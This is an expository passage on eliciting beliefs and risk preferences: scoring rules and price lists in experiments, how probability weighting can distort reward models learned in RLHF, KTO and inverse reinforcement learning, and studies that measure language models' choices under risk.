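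The list also works for someone who reduces everything to one lottery. Suppose she states a switch point q. With probability q, the experimenter draws a row in which she holds the bet on the event, which wins with probability p. Otherwise she holds a known chance between q and 1, which averages (1 + q)/2. Ignoring the small gaps between rows, her overall chance of winning is

qp + (1 − q)(1 + q)/2 = (1 + p²)/2 − (q − p)²/2.

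Her chance of winning is highest when q = p, and because there is only one prize, her weighting function again doesn't matter. But a mistake reduces that chance by less than it would under the binarized rule. Misreporting by ten percentage points lowers it by half a percentage point instead of one.

The list gives the same overall chances as a coin toss between the binarized rule and a simple bet on the event. Like the bonus that Kothiyal and colleagues add to a money rule, that bet ensures that the respondent is never better off when the event doesn't occur. The person who puts the chance of rain between 0.6 and 0.8 therefore states 0.6 for rain and 0.2 for dry weather when each list is the only one she faces. The 0.2 missing from the sum of her answers is the width of her range. But if the experimenter asks both questions and pays for one at random, she can use the random draw to hedge.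 She then states 0.6 and 0.4, and the range again can't be recovered from her answers.

In his slides, Healy argues that price lists are better because subjective-objective reduction implies statewise dominance, but not the reverse. Anyone who would report truthfully under all the rescaled binarized rules will therefore also answer the price list truthfully.

Experiments also give the list some support. According to Healy's 2020 note, Charles Holt and Angela Smith compared ways of eliciting beliefs that people had to update after seeing a signal. Answers were closest to the correct probabilities with a list, next closest when the experimenter described the same scheme in terms of a random number, and furthest with a quadratic scoring rule. But that scoring rule apparently paid money, so the result may not apply to the binarized version.

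### Who answers truthfully under which scheme?

Paying for one randomly chosen lottery choice elicits truthful answers from people who satisfy compound independence, and the binarized rule does so for people who reduce compound lotteries to simple ones. Someone who violates the independence axiom can't have both properties. In the table, "reduces" also means that the person treats beliefs like known chances.

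| Scheme | Weights probabilities and reduces | Weights probabilities and has compound independence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random payment for one of several lottery choices | May misreport | Truthful |
| BDM selling price | May misreport | Truthful if she treats each offer separately |
| Binarized scoring rule | Truthful | May misreport |
| Probability price list | Truthful | Truthful |

Many experiments measure both risk preferences and beliefs, and pay for only one answer. If a subject reduces the whole session to a single lottery, her belief reports are accurate, because a better chance of the prize in one task always improves the overall lottery. But her choices among lotteries can be distorted. If she has compound independence instead, her choices are accurate but her answers to the binarized rule can be distorted. An experimenter who estimates probability weighting from the choices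 and treats the belief reports as accurate assumes that the same people both reduce and don't reduce. Replacing the binarized rule with a price list removes this conflict for people with compound independence.

### When people see the incentives

Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested whether people respond to the binarized rule as the theory predicts. In each of ten rounds, University of Pittsburgh students saw a red urn and a blue urn and learned the chance that the computer had selected the red one, such as 3 in 10. They used a slider to report the probability of red. The correct answer was on the screen, so the researchers could count any other report as false. Students then updated their reports after seeing balls from the selected urn.

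Everyone learned that honest reporting would give them the best chance of winning an $8 prize. The groups, of about 60 students each, differed in what else they learned:

- **Full information.** The screen showed the chance of winning under each outcome as students moved the slider, and they received feedback after each round.
- **Calculator.** Students had the same information and a tool that worked out their overall chance of winning for any belief and report.
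- **No information.** Students knew nothing about how their reports affected their chances, except that honesty was best.
- **Description.** Students read how the computer would decide whether they won, but saw no numerical chances.

| Group | False reports, all rounds | When the true chance was one half | When it was 0.2, 0.3, 0.7 or 0.8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full information | 41.5% | 24.6% | 52.8% |
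| Calculator | 32.5% | 21.6% | 39.8% |
| No information | 21.7% | 23.8% | 20.3% |
| Description | 24.5% | 19.6% | 27.8% |

Only 15% of students with full information were truthful in every round, compared with 50% of those with no information. In the full-information group, false reports were off by 17 percentage points on average, so most were not mistakes in moving the slider. When the true chance wasn't one half, 28% of this group's reports moved towards one half and 17% moved towards the nearer extreme, compared with 6% and 11% in the no-information group.

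A fifth group started without information but saw its chances of winning after each round. False reports rose from 22% in the first two rounds to 34% in the last two. Learning about the incentives seems to have made these students less truthful.

Probability weighting without reduction doesn't explain the pull towards one half very well. If the inverse-S agent values the binarized rule stage by stage, she reports about 0.89 when her belief is 0.7 and 0.93 when it is 0.8, exaggerating her confidence both times. The pessimistic agent reports one half at 0.7 but 0.92 at 0.8, whereas Danz and colleagues estimated a stronger pull towards one half at 0.8 than at 0.7. Measured risk attitudes didn't predict false reports either.

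A simpler explanation is that people compared the two chances without giving enough weight to how likely each outcome was. Moving from an honest report of 0.8 to 0.7 lowers the chance of winning by 5 percentage points if red is selected and raises it by 15 points if blue is selected. This looks attractive to anyone who forgets that red is four times as likely, and it lowers the overall chance of winning by only one percentage point. One student explained staying at 50% by writing that "you get a 75% chance of getting the $8 anyways".

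The calculator addressed this mistake directly and removed the pull towards one half, but false reports remained more common than in the no-information group. In a rough breakdown, Danz and colleagues attribute a quarter of the full-information group's false reports at uneven odds to difficulty in combining the chances, 37% to other features of the incentives, and the rest to the task itself.

They also tested the incentives without mentioning beliefs. They showed 162 people 11 pairs of lottery tickets, with the same chances of winning that the binarized rule offers for reports of 0, 0.1, and so on up to 1. Each pair had a red and a blue ticket, and people knew that the red one had a 20% or 30% chance of counting. Most did not choose the pair with the highest overall chance of winning. When the red ticket had a 20% chance of counting, 51% chose a pair whose two tickets had closer chances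 of winning than those in the best pair, and 20% chose a pair whose chances were further apart. Nobody had told them which pair was best, so the result shows how the incentives work without the accompanying advice.

### Does the result replicate?

Danz and colleagues found a similar effect when participants were not shown the correct answer on the screen. They repeated a well-known study of gender and competition with students from the University of California, Santa Barbara, who reported their chance of coming first in a group of four on a task that involved adding numbers. When students received no information about the incentives, men's reports were 15 percentage points higher than those of women who had performed equally well. When they received the information, the gap was only 4 points and no longer statistically significant. A researcher who provided the information might therefore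 conclude that men were no more confident than women.

Agyeah, Samad and Drujano-Ochoa (2025), in *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"*, reanalysed the original laboratory data and confirmed that reported beliefs were biased towards one half. This makes an error in the analysis unlikely, but it adds no new participants. Lehmann (2025), in *Replication*, planned to recruit 140 people at a conference to predict outcomes of the UK National Lottery, but recruited only 8, too few to support a conclusion.

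Experiments at Ohio State University gave a different result. In *Testing Elicitation Mechanisms via Team Chat*, Healy and Kagel looked for deliberate misreporting by having pairs of students agree on a report in an online chat. Students also answered alone. The table uses figures from Healy's slides to show how often individuals answered two easy questions correctly.

| True probability | Price list | Binarized rule | No incentive information |
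| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 91.7% | 96.6% | 92.1% |
| 50% | 91.5% | 84.8% | 93.7% |

Very few teams discussed reporting something other than what they believed. Eleven teams using the binarized rule experimented with its calculator, mostly on questions they found hard, compared with one team using the list. One team changed its answer from 90 to 100 after noticing that 100 "gets the higher probability". Healy also ran an online experiment with about 100 American adults per group and concluded that he could not replicate the Pittsburgh result.

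Healy's participants typed a number instead of moving a slider, saw different screens and faced a rescaled version of the binarized rule. He suggests that a slider encourages inexact answers and that constantly changing payment information distracts people. The slider can't be the whole explanation, because the Pittsburgh students without incentive information used the same one and made far fewer false reports. The easy questions in the chat experiment also had answers at or near one half, where a pull towards one half would be hard to detect.

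Accurate reports don't prove that the incentives worked, either. Healy and Kagel also tried a rule that pays a chance q of the prize if the event occurs and 1 − q if it doesn't. Under this rule, a respondent who wants the prize should report 0 or 1. In preliminary results from more than 30 people, only one mentioned this in the chat, and that person's partner dismissed it. Most people seem to have reported what they thought was correct even though the rule rewarded exaggeration.

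### Is it worth paying for beliefs at all?

If people tend to be honest without incentives, payment schemes mainly have to make them think. *Online Belief Elicitation Methods* (Burdea and Woon, 2021) compared the binarized rule, a random-number version of the price list and a flat fee among 470 online workers. On questions with known odds, such as those of a die roll, average accuracy did not differ between the methods. The flat fee took the least time, and workers found the random-number scheme hardest to understand. But when asked about facts or about what other people knew, workers on the flat fee were the most likely to answer exactly 50%, and those under the binarized rule were the least likely. Less educated workers also judged known odds more accurately when a scheme rewarded accuracy.

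Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon later compared methods in *A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online* and found that both paid schemes took significantly more mental effort than simply asking. In Healy and Kagel's experiment, people without incentive information did as well as the others on easy questions but worst on hard ones. Healy suggests that the details of a payment scheme distract people when the answer is obvious but may help them concentrate when it isn't.

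*PJ's Elicitation Toolbox* recommends using the price list but explaining it in the opening instructions, then having people type a single number on a screen that doesn't have to show the list.

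## What goes wrong when a system learns values from people who weight probabilities?

Chatbot developers also need to find out what people value so they can train their models accordingly. A common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes three basic steps. Developers first train a language model to answer users' questions. They then collect people's preferences between answers and use them to train a reward model, which scores each answer. Finally, they train the language model to produce answers with high scores. RLHF is now one part of a longer process, in which models also practise on tasks with checkable answers, but it is still the main method for teaching style and preferences that are hard to put into words.

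Raters in this process normally compare answers rather than lotteries, but the last step treats their choices as if they revealed an expected utility function.

### Where the reward scale comes from

To get from choices to scores, developers need a theory of how choices depend on rewards. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain that one widely used theory is the Bradley-Terry model. If answers A and B have rewards r(A) and r(B), a rater prefers A with probability

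P = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

Equal rewards give a probability of one half, and a larger gap makes the choice more predictable. Developers look for the rewards that make the observed choices most likely. Rearranging the formula shows what they find:

r(A) − r(B) = ln(P / (1 − P)).

If raters pick A over B 73% of the time, A's reward is 1 higher than B's. If they pick A 95% of the time, the gap is about 3. Adding the same amount to both rewards doesn't change how often raters pick A, so we can infer only the difference between rewards from their choices.

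The Bradley-Terry model infers the size of a difference in utility from how consistently raters choose. It places B halfway between A and C if raters prefer A to B as often as they prefer B to C. Expected utility theory instead uses choices among lotteries, and places B halfway if a person finds B exactly as good as an even chance of A or C. The Bradley-Terry estimate also depends on the kind of noise the model assumes. Under Bradley-Terry, 99.9% agreement implies a gap seven times as large as 73% agreement does. If errors were normally distributed, the gap would be five times as large.

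Training maximises a language model's expected reward over its possible answers to a question, minus a penalty for moving too far from the original model. The gap between two answers' rewards, which came from agreement among raters, therefore determines which risks are worth taking.

Suppose 95% of raters prefer an answer without typing errors to the same answer with several, but only 60% prefer an answer with the correct dose of a drug to one with the wrong dose, because the mistake is hard to spot. The reward gap is 2.9 for the typing errors and 0.4 for the dose. Leaving the penalty aside, training would then favour a model that always gets the dose wrong over one that makes several typing errors in every seventh answer. No rater has expressed that preference, and the problem would arise even if every rater maximised expected utility.

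### When can probability weighting affect a rating?

A rater who knows what both answers are worth has no probabilities to weight, so she picks the better one, as an expected utility maximiser would. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, prove a similar result for people who act over several steps. If every action has only one possible outcome, a person's attitude to risk does not affect her best plan.

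Probability weighting can affect a rating when the rater is unsure whether an answer is right, when she judges behaviour whose results depend on chance, or when she evaluates lotteries directly. The last case raises the same problems that experimenters face.

*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a rater comparing two routes for a self-driving car. One is short but runs along the edge of a cliff, and the other is longer and safe. The short route is better if the car can follow it perfectly, but a clumsy car may go over the edge, so the rater's preference depends on how capable she thinks the car is. In a study, changing people's beliefs about an agent's abilities significantly changed their preferences.

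Weighting could distort such a preference even if the rater's belief is correct. Suppose she thinks the car has a 1% chance of going over the cliff, and she weights probabilities like the inverse-S agent, who gives a 1% chance of the worst outcome a weight of 0.088. If a crash is 10 times as bad for her as the time saved is good, she finds the two routes about equally attractive. A learner that is given the 1% figure and models her as maximising expected reward would infer that a crash is 99 times as bad for her as the time saved is good.

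### A rater who is unsure

Chatbot answers raise a similar problem when raters can't check them. In this made-up example, a rater with the inverse-S agent's weights compares two answers. The bold answer is worth 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The hedged answer has a known worth below 1, whatever the truth is.

| Confidence that the bold answer is right | Its expected worth | Its worth to the rater | Worth of the hedged answer | She prefers |
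| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.70 | Hedged |
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.15 | Bold |

Both choices go against expected worth. Suppose also that her choices are noisy as Bradley-Terry assumes, with a reward gap ten times the difference in worth to her. At 80% confidence, she picks the bold answer 28% of the time, whereas a rater who went by expected worth would pick it 73% of the time. The reward model scores the bold answer 0.93 lower than the hedged one instead of 1 higher. At 10% confidence, it scores the bold answer 0.36 higher instead of 0.5 lower.

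The reward model has learned her decision weights. If the language model's answers are right as often as she expects, training on this reward encourages it to hedge when it has an 80% chance of being right and to guess when it has a 10% chance. Hedging in the first case loses 0.1 per question by the original measure of worth, and guessing in the second loses 0.05.

A learner that knows how confident she was can make a different mistake. Suppose it assumes that she goes by expected worth, that a right answer is worth 1, and that a wrong answer has some unknown worth v. Her first choice requires

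0.8 + 0.2v < 0.7,

so v is below −0.5. Her second choice requires

0.1 + 0.9v > 0.15,

so v is above 0.05. The learner would have to conclude that she finds errors harmful in one case and mildly useful in the other, or dismiss one of her choices as noise.

The system can explain both choices if it also adjusts the worth of a right answer. A straight line fitted to her valuations at 10%, 20% and so on up to 90% confidence makes a right answer worth 0.74 and a wrong one worth 0.12. But when she is certain, a system using these rewards ranks a hedge worth 0.8 above an answer she knows is right, although she would choose the right answer.

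Ordinary risk aversion could explain why the rater chose the hedged answer at 80% confidence, but not why she chose the bold one at 10%. A rater with square-root utility values the bold answer the same as a sure 0.64 at 80% confidence and a sure 0.01 at 10%, so she prefers the hedged answer both times. Comparisons at several confidence levels can help reveal probability weighting. But if every bet has the same single prize, raising the utility and weighting functions to the same positive power predicts the same choices, so the data can't determine that power.

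The result also depends on whether each rater is unsure or the raters disagree with each other. Suppose 80% of raters are certain that the bold answer is right and the rest are certain that it is wrong. None of them faces a gamble, so 80% choose the bold answer over the hedge worth 0.7, and its learned reward is 1.4 higher. Probability weighting doesn't affect this result, but neither does the size of the stakes. If only 60% were certain that the bold answer was right, it would still get the higher reward, although an answer with a 60% chance of being right is worth less than the hedge.

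It is unclear how large these effects are in real feedback. Dandekar and colleagues did not measure how raters weight probabilities, and neither did the researchers who developed KTO, a training method based on prospect theory. Estimates from money gambles are a rough substitute and may not carry over to judgments about text.

### Prospect theory without probability weighting

Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) trains a language model on answers that a person has individually labeled desirable or undesirable, instead of on comparisons between answers. It doesn't need a separate reward model. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, compare it mainly with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model directly on pairs of answers.

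DPO relies on the fact that the model maximising expected reward minus the usual penalty is the original model with each answer's probability multiplied by e^(r/β) and then rescaled. Here r is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty. DPO can therefore calculate an answer's reward, up to a constant for each question, from how much training has raised its probability. It also assumes that choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, so its reward scale still comes from the noise in those choices.

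KTO uses the same idea but defines an answer's reward r as the logarithm of its probability under the new model divided by its probability under the original. It compares r with a reference point z, which is a measure of how far the model's answers have moved overall. Training then maximises the average of

λ_D σ(β(r − z)) for desirable answers, and

λ_U σ(β(z − r)) for undesirable ones.

Here σ is the S-shaped logistic curve from the Bradley-Terry formula, β controls how quickly it flattens, and the two λs set how much each kind of answer counts.

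| Part of prospect theory | What KTO does with it |
| --- | --- |
| Reference point | Keeps it |
| Sensitivity that fades away from the reference point | Keeps it, but with a logistic curve because the original formula was numerically unstable |
| Loss aversion | Allows it, but counts both kinds of answer equally by default |
| Probability weighting | Drops it |

Loss aversion did not help much. After adjusting for the numbers of desirable and undesirable answers, Ethayarajh and colleagues generally got the best results by weighting desirable answers 1 to 1.5 times as heavily as undesirable ones. They suggest that giving undesirable answers more weight may suit tasks where avoiding harm matters more, such as preventing toxic answers.

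"KTO: Model Alignment as Prospect Theoretic Optimization" drops probability weighting because people don't see the full probability distribution of a language model's outputs. A rater who reads one answer doesn't know what else the model might have written, but if she is unsure whether that answer is right, she still faces a gamble. Depending on the standard she has in mind, the rater in the example may mark a bold answer as undesirable when she is 80% confident it is right, and a wild guess as desirable when she is only 10% confident. KTO trains on those labels and has no way to correct them.

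In its developers' tests, KTO performed as well as or better than DPO on models with 1 billion to 30 billion parameters. The table shows both methods' scores on a mathematics test (GSM8K) and a set of difficult reasoning tasks (BIG-Bench Hard) after training the same starting model on the same preference dataset.

| Training | Mathematics | Reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting model | 39.0 | 46.3 |
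| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 |
| KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| KTO without the reference point | 49.5 | 49.0 |
| KTO with a curve that is concave everywhere | 42.5 | 43.2 |
| KTO with a straight line | 42.0 | 6.1 |

The S-shaped curve clearly helped, but this doesn't mean raters value answers as prospect theory predicts. Because the curve is flat at both ends, training largely ignores answers whose rewards are very high or very low. Ethayarajh and colleagues point out that a desirable answer with a very low reward may be mislabeled. A method that ignores such examples can do better whatever the raters' attitudes to risk, though it may also miss difficult examples that matter.

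Other results suggest that the form of feedback matters less than one might expect. A simple method that gave preferred answers a reward of +1 and rejected answers −1 performed as well as DPO on every model except the largest. KTO also beat DPO on a 7-billion-parameter model after the researchers threw away up to 90% of the desirable answers. They still concluded that no single method of this kind is best in every setting.

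*MR-Align* (2025) draws on KTO in trying to make reasoning models more factual. *SLIME* (2026) describes KTO as matching or exceeding methods like DPO even without paired data, but this repeats the original finding and isn't an independent comparison.

### Inferring values from what people do

Robotics researchers have taken probability weighting more seriously, because robots often observe people acting under risk. In inverse reinforcement learning, a system observes someone's actions and infers the rewards that would explain them. Researchers usually assume that the person maximises expected reward, perhaps with some random mistakes. Several groups have replaced this assumption, but they differ in the information they give the system in advance.

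Ratliff and Mazumdar (2017), in *Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, assume the rewards are known and infer how the person responds to gains and losses. Their model has a reference point, curvature and loss aversion, but no separate probability weighting function. They tested it on simulated agents moving around a grid, where moves went in the intended direction 93% of the time.

Their method learned to imitate each agent closely from 1,000 recorded journeys. The error measure was total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of actions. The average distance was between 0.01 and 0.05 for agents with prospect-theory preferences. In a second test, they fitted an exponential utility function to an agent that followed prospect theory. The error was 0.054, compared with 0.015 for the correct model.

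Even the wrong model reproduced the agent's most likely path. A system can therefore predict what someone will usually do in a familiar setting but be wrong about why she does it. Another test used real prices and travel times from a ride-sharing company in Washington, D.C., but the passengers were again simulated.

In *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods*, Singh, Lacotte and colleagues (2017) tried to infer real people's costs and attitudes to risk. They assumed that a person judges each action by its highest expected cost over a set of possible probabilities, much like the forecaster with a range of beliefs. The person is risk neutral if the set contains only the true probabilities, and considers only the worst case if it contains every possible probability distribution.

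Ten people followed an erratic car in a driving simulator, staying as close as possible without hitting it. With one minute of training data from each person, the method captured driving styles from nearly risk neutral to very cautious. It predicted their behaviour better than a risk-neutral model did, especially when a collision was possible.

A model that assumes attitudes between risk neutrality and worst-case thinking suits the pessimistic agent, who treats an even chance of winning as if it were 25%. The inverse-S agent doesn't fit, because she values a 10% chance of $100 at $18.60 and no attitude in that range would make her pay more than $10. A system using this model would have to explain her taste for long shots by overstating how much she values the prize.

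### Do people act as the weighting function predicts?

*When Humans Aren't Optimal* (Kwon, Biyik and colleagues, 2020) compares a full prospect-theory model, including the inverse-S weighting formula, with a "noisy rational" model in which people usually choose the action with the highest expected reward.

In one study, 30 online workers imagined driving a rental car towards a yellow light. If they stopped, they would return the car late and pay a fee. If they accelerated and the light turned red, they would pay a $500 fine. When the light had a 95% chance of turning red, most people sensibly stopped. Most also stopped when the chance was only 5%, although accelerating had the higher expected reward.

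The two models fitted about equally well at 95%, but prospect theory fitted much better at 5%. With Tversky and Kahneman's estimate for losses, a 5% chance has a weight of about 0.11, so people act as if the fine were about twice as likely as it is, which makes them more inclined to stop.

A second study had people build a tower of cups with a robot arm. A stable tower earned 20 points. An unstable tower earned 105 points if it stood, but it collapsed 80% of the time, so its expected value was 21 points. Most of the 50 online participants chose the stable tower, and the prospect-theory model again fitted their choices better.

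But the usual inverse-S weights predict the opposite choice. An agent with these weights gives a 20% chance a weight of 0.261, so she values the unstable tower at about 27 points. She still prefers it if her utility has the slight curvature that Tversky and Kahneman estimated. The fitted model must therefore have used stronger curvature or different weights. It had six adjustable parameters, compared with one for the noisy rational model, and the researchers scored both models on the choices they had used to fit them. The better fit shows that the simpler model was too rigid, since it can't predict that most people will choose the option with the lower expected reward, but it doesn't show that probability weighting was the reason they chose it.

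A laboratory test with ten people gives better evidence that the prospect-theory model is useful. They chose the stable tower in 75% of trials. The robot that modeled people as noisily rational predicted they would build the unstable one, so it often reached for the same cup they did. With the prospect-theory model, the robot got in the way less and the pairs finished significantly faster. In both studies, however, the robot was given the rewards and probabilities and had to predict what people would do, which is easier than learning what they value.

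Tian, Sun and Tomizuka (2020), in *Bounded Risk-Sensitive Markov Games*, tried to recover rewards and probability weighting together. They simulated pairs of players who had to leave a room without colliding. The players weighted probabilities and thought only one or two steps ahead about each other. From 100 recorded games, their method inferred rewards whose correlation with the true ones averaged 0.88. A risk-neutral method reached 0.54, but it also ignored the players' limited reasoning, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of weighting. The simulated players also followed exactly the type of model that their method assumed.

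### Asking better questions

A system that only observes people's choices may never encounter the ones that would distinguish two explanations of their behaviour. Lazzati and Metelli study this problem for people who maximise expected utility. In their example, someone chooses between €50 for sure and a gamble that pays €150 or nothing. She may take the gamble if she has already earned €1,000 but refuse it if she has earned nothing. Standard methods assume that past earnings don't affect her choice, so they can't represent this behaviour.

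One method takes the rewards as given and infers a utility function for the total amount earned. But many utility functions can explain the same behaviour in one setting and predict different behaviour in another. Researchers have proved that a system using this method may therefore mispredict what a person will do if either the rewards or the probabilities change. Observing the person in several settings reduces the problem.

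*Eliciting Risk Aversion with Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Interactive Questioning* (Cheng, Coache and Jaimungal, 2023) instead lets the learner design the settings. In the simplest version, the learner chooses how likely each outcome is under each action, and the person picks an action. The person weights probabilities by rank and gives extra weight to bad outcomes, as the pessimistic agent does. The paper proves that random questions eventually reveal both the person's costs and her weights, as long as the true combination is on a finite list of candidates. In simulations, carefully chosen questions identified the combination much faster than random ones. The method is close to how economists measure utility, and it also depends on truthful answers and a suitable list of theories.

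### How much does a wrong model matter?

A rough allowance for probability weighting might be enough if small errors in the model of behaviour led only to small errors in the inferred values. Skalse and Abate have examined when this holds. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), they set out to find exactly which wrong assumptions each model of behaviour can tolerate. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they asked how far the inferred rewards can be from the true ones.

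Researchers have concluded that inverse reinforcement learning is highly sensitive to many plausible mistakes. For a very wide class of models, an arbitrarily small change in the observed behaviour can rule out any guarantee that the inferred rewards are accurate. An arbitrarily small mistake about how much the person discounts the future, or about the probabilities that link actions to results, can do the same.

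The Bradley-Terry formula illustrates the first problem. If people choose A over B 99.9% of the time, the reward gap is 6.9, and if they choose it 99.99% of the time, the gap is 9.2. Few datasets would let us distinguish these frequencies, yet the second gap is a third larger.

The result about probabilities is especially relevant to weighting because, in a single choice, someone who weights probabilities behaves like an expected-reward maximiser who has the probabilities wrong. The inverse-S agent acts as if an 80% chance were 61%, which is a large mistake. Skalse and Abate's result doesn't establish how large the resulting error will be in a particular case, but it gives no reason to expect a small one.

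Adding a weighting function to the model removes one source of error but may introduce another, because weights measured in one setting often fit poorly in others. Skalse and Abate think models of human behaviour can keep getting more accurate but will never be completely free of misspecification.

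## Do language models weight probabilities, and can their preferences be elicited?

Language models increasingly make risky choices, for instance when they recommend investments or act for a user whose instructions leave a tradeoff open. Researchers have given them the gambles that economists give people and fitted the same formulas to their answers. When a gamble is plainly about money, reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before answering, usually choose the option with the higher expected value. Other models depart from expected value more often, but how they depart from it changes with the wording and order of the options. Few of the results look like a stable inverse-S weighting function.

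### How researchers measure a model's choices

The usual test is a forced choice. Researchers describe two options, labelled A and B, and ask the model to answer with one letter. Models' answers are normally partly random, so researchers ask the same question many times in separate conversations and count the answers.

If a model's internals are public, they can skip the counting. Before writing each token (a word or piece of a word), a model computes a score for every token it knows. Ignoring all tokens except A and B, it writes A with probability

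1 / (1 + e^(−(s_A − s_B)/T)),

where s_A and s_B are the two scores and T is the temperature, a setting that controls randomness. When T is 1, this is the Bradley-Terry formula with scores in place of rewards. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, therefore read the scores as utilities. With people, economists have to infer utilities from noisy choices, but here they can observe the gap directly.

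Buchanan and Foster tested 12 models that answered without reasoning first. Each choice was between two portfolios, described by their expected return μ and standard deviation σ in percent. They modelled a portfolio's value as

V = μ − β(μ² + σ²),

where a higher β means more risk aversion. Every model was risk averse, with β between 0.003 and 0.011. Suppose one portfolio returns 10% with a standard deviation of 30%, and another returns 5% with a standard deviation of 15%. A model prefers the riskier one if β is below 5/750, or 0.0067. By these estimates, Qwen 3 14B would usually take the riskier portfolio and Ministral 3 8B the safer one.

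This test can't detect probability weighting, because the prompts contain no probabilities. A pessimist who overweights bad outcomes would also want a higher return for a wider spread. To estimate decision weights, researchers have to state probabilities and vary them.

### Do the fitted weights bend?

*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) estimated certainty equivalents for a small reasoning model by offering it choices between lotteries and sure amounts. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) compared 20 models with 360 people on three pairs of lotteries, varying the order, the framing and the explanation requested. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used a betting game in which players saw ten red and blue boxes, one of which hid a coin, and staked part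 of their points on a colour.

| Study | Models | Fitted probability weighting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tak and colleagues | Qwen3-4B, reasoning first | Close to linear |
| Ge and colleagues | Seven leading commercial and open models | Small chances slightly overweighted in six, underweighted in one |
| Li and colleagues | Five models from 2024 and 2025 | Small chances underweighted, large ones overweighted |

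These results conflict less than they seem to, because two of the three tests provide little evidence about weights. In the formula that Ge and colleagues used, a parameter of 1 means no distortion, and lower values mean that small chances get too much weight. They estimated 0.81 for GPT-5.1 and 0.79 for people. But the reasoning models' choices correlated at 0.86 to 1 with those of a risk-neutral expected value maximiser, while people's correlated at only 0.14.

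A few choices can't identify a weighting function. Someone whose utility equals money takes a 70% chance of $100 over a sure $50 if she gives the 70% a weight above 0.5. The inverse-S agent gives it 0.53, so she takes the gamble, as an expected value maximiser would. The two would choose differently only if the sure amount were between $53 and $70.

Ge and colleagues also fitted a second formula, with a separate parameter for loss aversion. It described people's choices about as well as the first, but its estimate of their weighting parameter was 0.13 instead of 0.79. Ge and colleagues warn against treating any of these numbers as precise.

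In the betting game, all five models chose the more common colour nearly every time, whereas people often didn't when the split was six to four. Anyone who prefers a better chance of winning should choose the more common colour, however they weight probabilities, so the models' large fitted distortion may partly reflect how consistently they made that choice. The models differed much more in how much they staked. DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini staked about 90% of their points whatever the odds, while Gemini 1.5 Pro typically staked less than 30%. People raised their stakes as the odds improved.

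Some models' choices don't fit any standard formula well. Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, fitted many utility functions to six open models' choices between randomly generated lotteries. On new choices, the best function for each model predicted between 60% and 94% of its answers. Guessing would get half of them right, so a risk-aversion estimate for the model at 60% means very little. A standard financial questionnaire rated all six models as having average risk tolerance, so it didn't reveal these differences.

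The model at 60% was a reasoning model, whereas Ge and colleagues could predict reasoning models' choices almost perfectly. But it had only 8 billion parameters, was trained to imitate a larger model, and was tested on random lotteries instead of variations on three pairs.

A good fit to prospect theory can also mislead about how far choices depart from expected value. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), prospect theory best described the choices of eight out of nine models, although choices largely followed expected value. The theory's extra parameters captured smaller departures, such as a preference for the sure option when expected values were equal. In these choices, losses counted between 0.88 and 1.59 times as much as gains, compared with about two times for people. But when the models rated outcomes one at a time, gains and losses had unequal effects.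 The form of the question affected the answer, as it does when people choose one bet but put a higher price on another.

### Reasoning, order and wording

Ge and colleagues found that the order of the options, a gain or loss framing, and a request for an explanation hardly affected reasoning models but strongly affected non-reasoning models. They then compared open models that shared a starting point but had different later training, and training in mathematical reasoning seemed to be the main cause of the difference. Tak and colleagues found that models obeyed the axioms of expected utility more often when they reasoned first.

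Even reasoning models moved away from expected value when the prompt listed past outcomes, such as 15 payments of $100 and 5 of nothing, instead of stating the chances. Yet the weighting parameter fitted to their choices rose from just over 0.8 to about 1, which would normally suggest less distortion. This is another reason to be cautious about treating the parameter as a measure of distortion.

Asking a model to explain itself isn't a substitute for training it to reason. Buchanan and Foster asked four of their models to reason before choosing, and the bias towards one position became stronger in all four. For portfolios returning about 10%, being listed first had affected Llama 3.1 8B's choices as much as roughly 5 percentage points of extra return. With reasoning, the effect rose to about 16 points, the whole range of returns in the experiment.

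Position matters most when the options are close. Buchanan and Foster showed seven open models each pair in both orders and counted how often a model picked the same position both times:

| Type of choice | Decided by position |
| --- | --- |
| One portfolio has a higher return and less risk | 0% |
| Higher return comes with more risk | 14% |
| Both have the same fitted utility | 42% |

Researchers can cancel most of this bias by averaging over both orders, but they can't average over every possible wording. When Buchanan and Foster replaced their sentences with a compact table, Ministral 3 8B's estimated β fell from 0.0114 to 0.0043. In the earlier example, the model would go from choosing the safer portfolio 59% of the time to choosing the riskier one 55% of the time, so an investor who relied on it would get different advice.

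### What happens when expected values are equal

Framing studies often give every option the same expected value, so a risk-neutral chooser is indifferent among them. Payne (2025), in *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk*, did this in stories about business, careers, sport and military crises. Each story had one version about gains and another about losses, and five models chose among a safe, a moderate and a risky option.

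In the sports story, models chose the riskiest play 86% of the time when their team was behind and 1% of the time when the score was tied. This matches prospect theory, in which people take more risks to avoid losses. The effect reversed in the career story, where 87% chose the safe option in the loss version and 42% chose it in the gain version. In a story about a business merger, the framing made little difference. According to Payne, the effect disappeared when the problem appeared in purely mathematical form.

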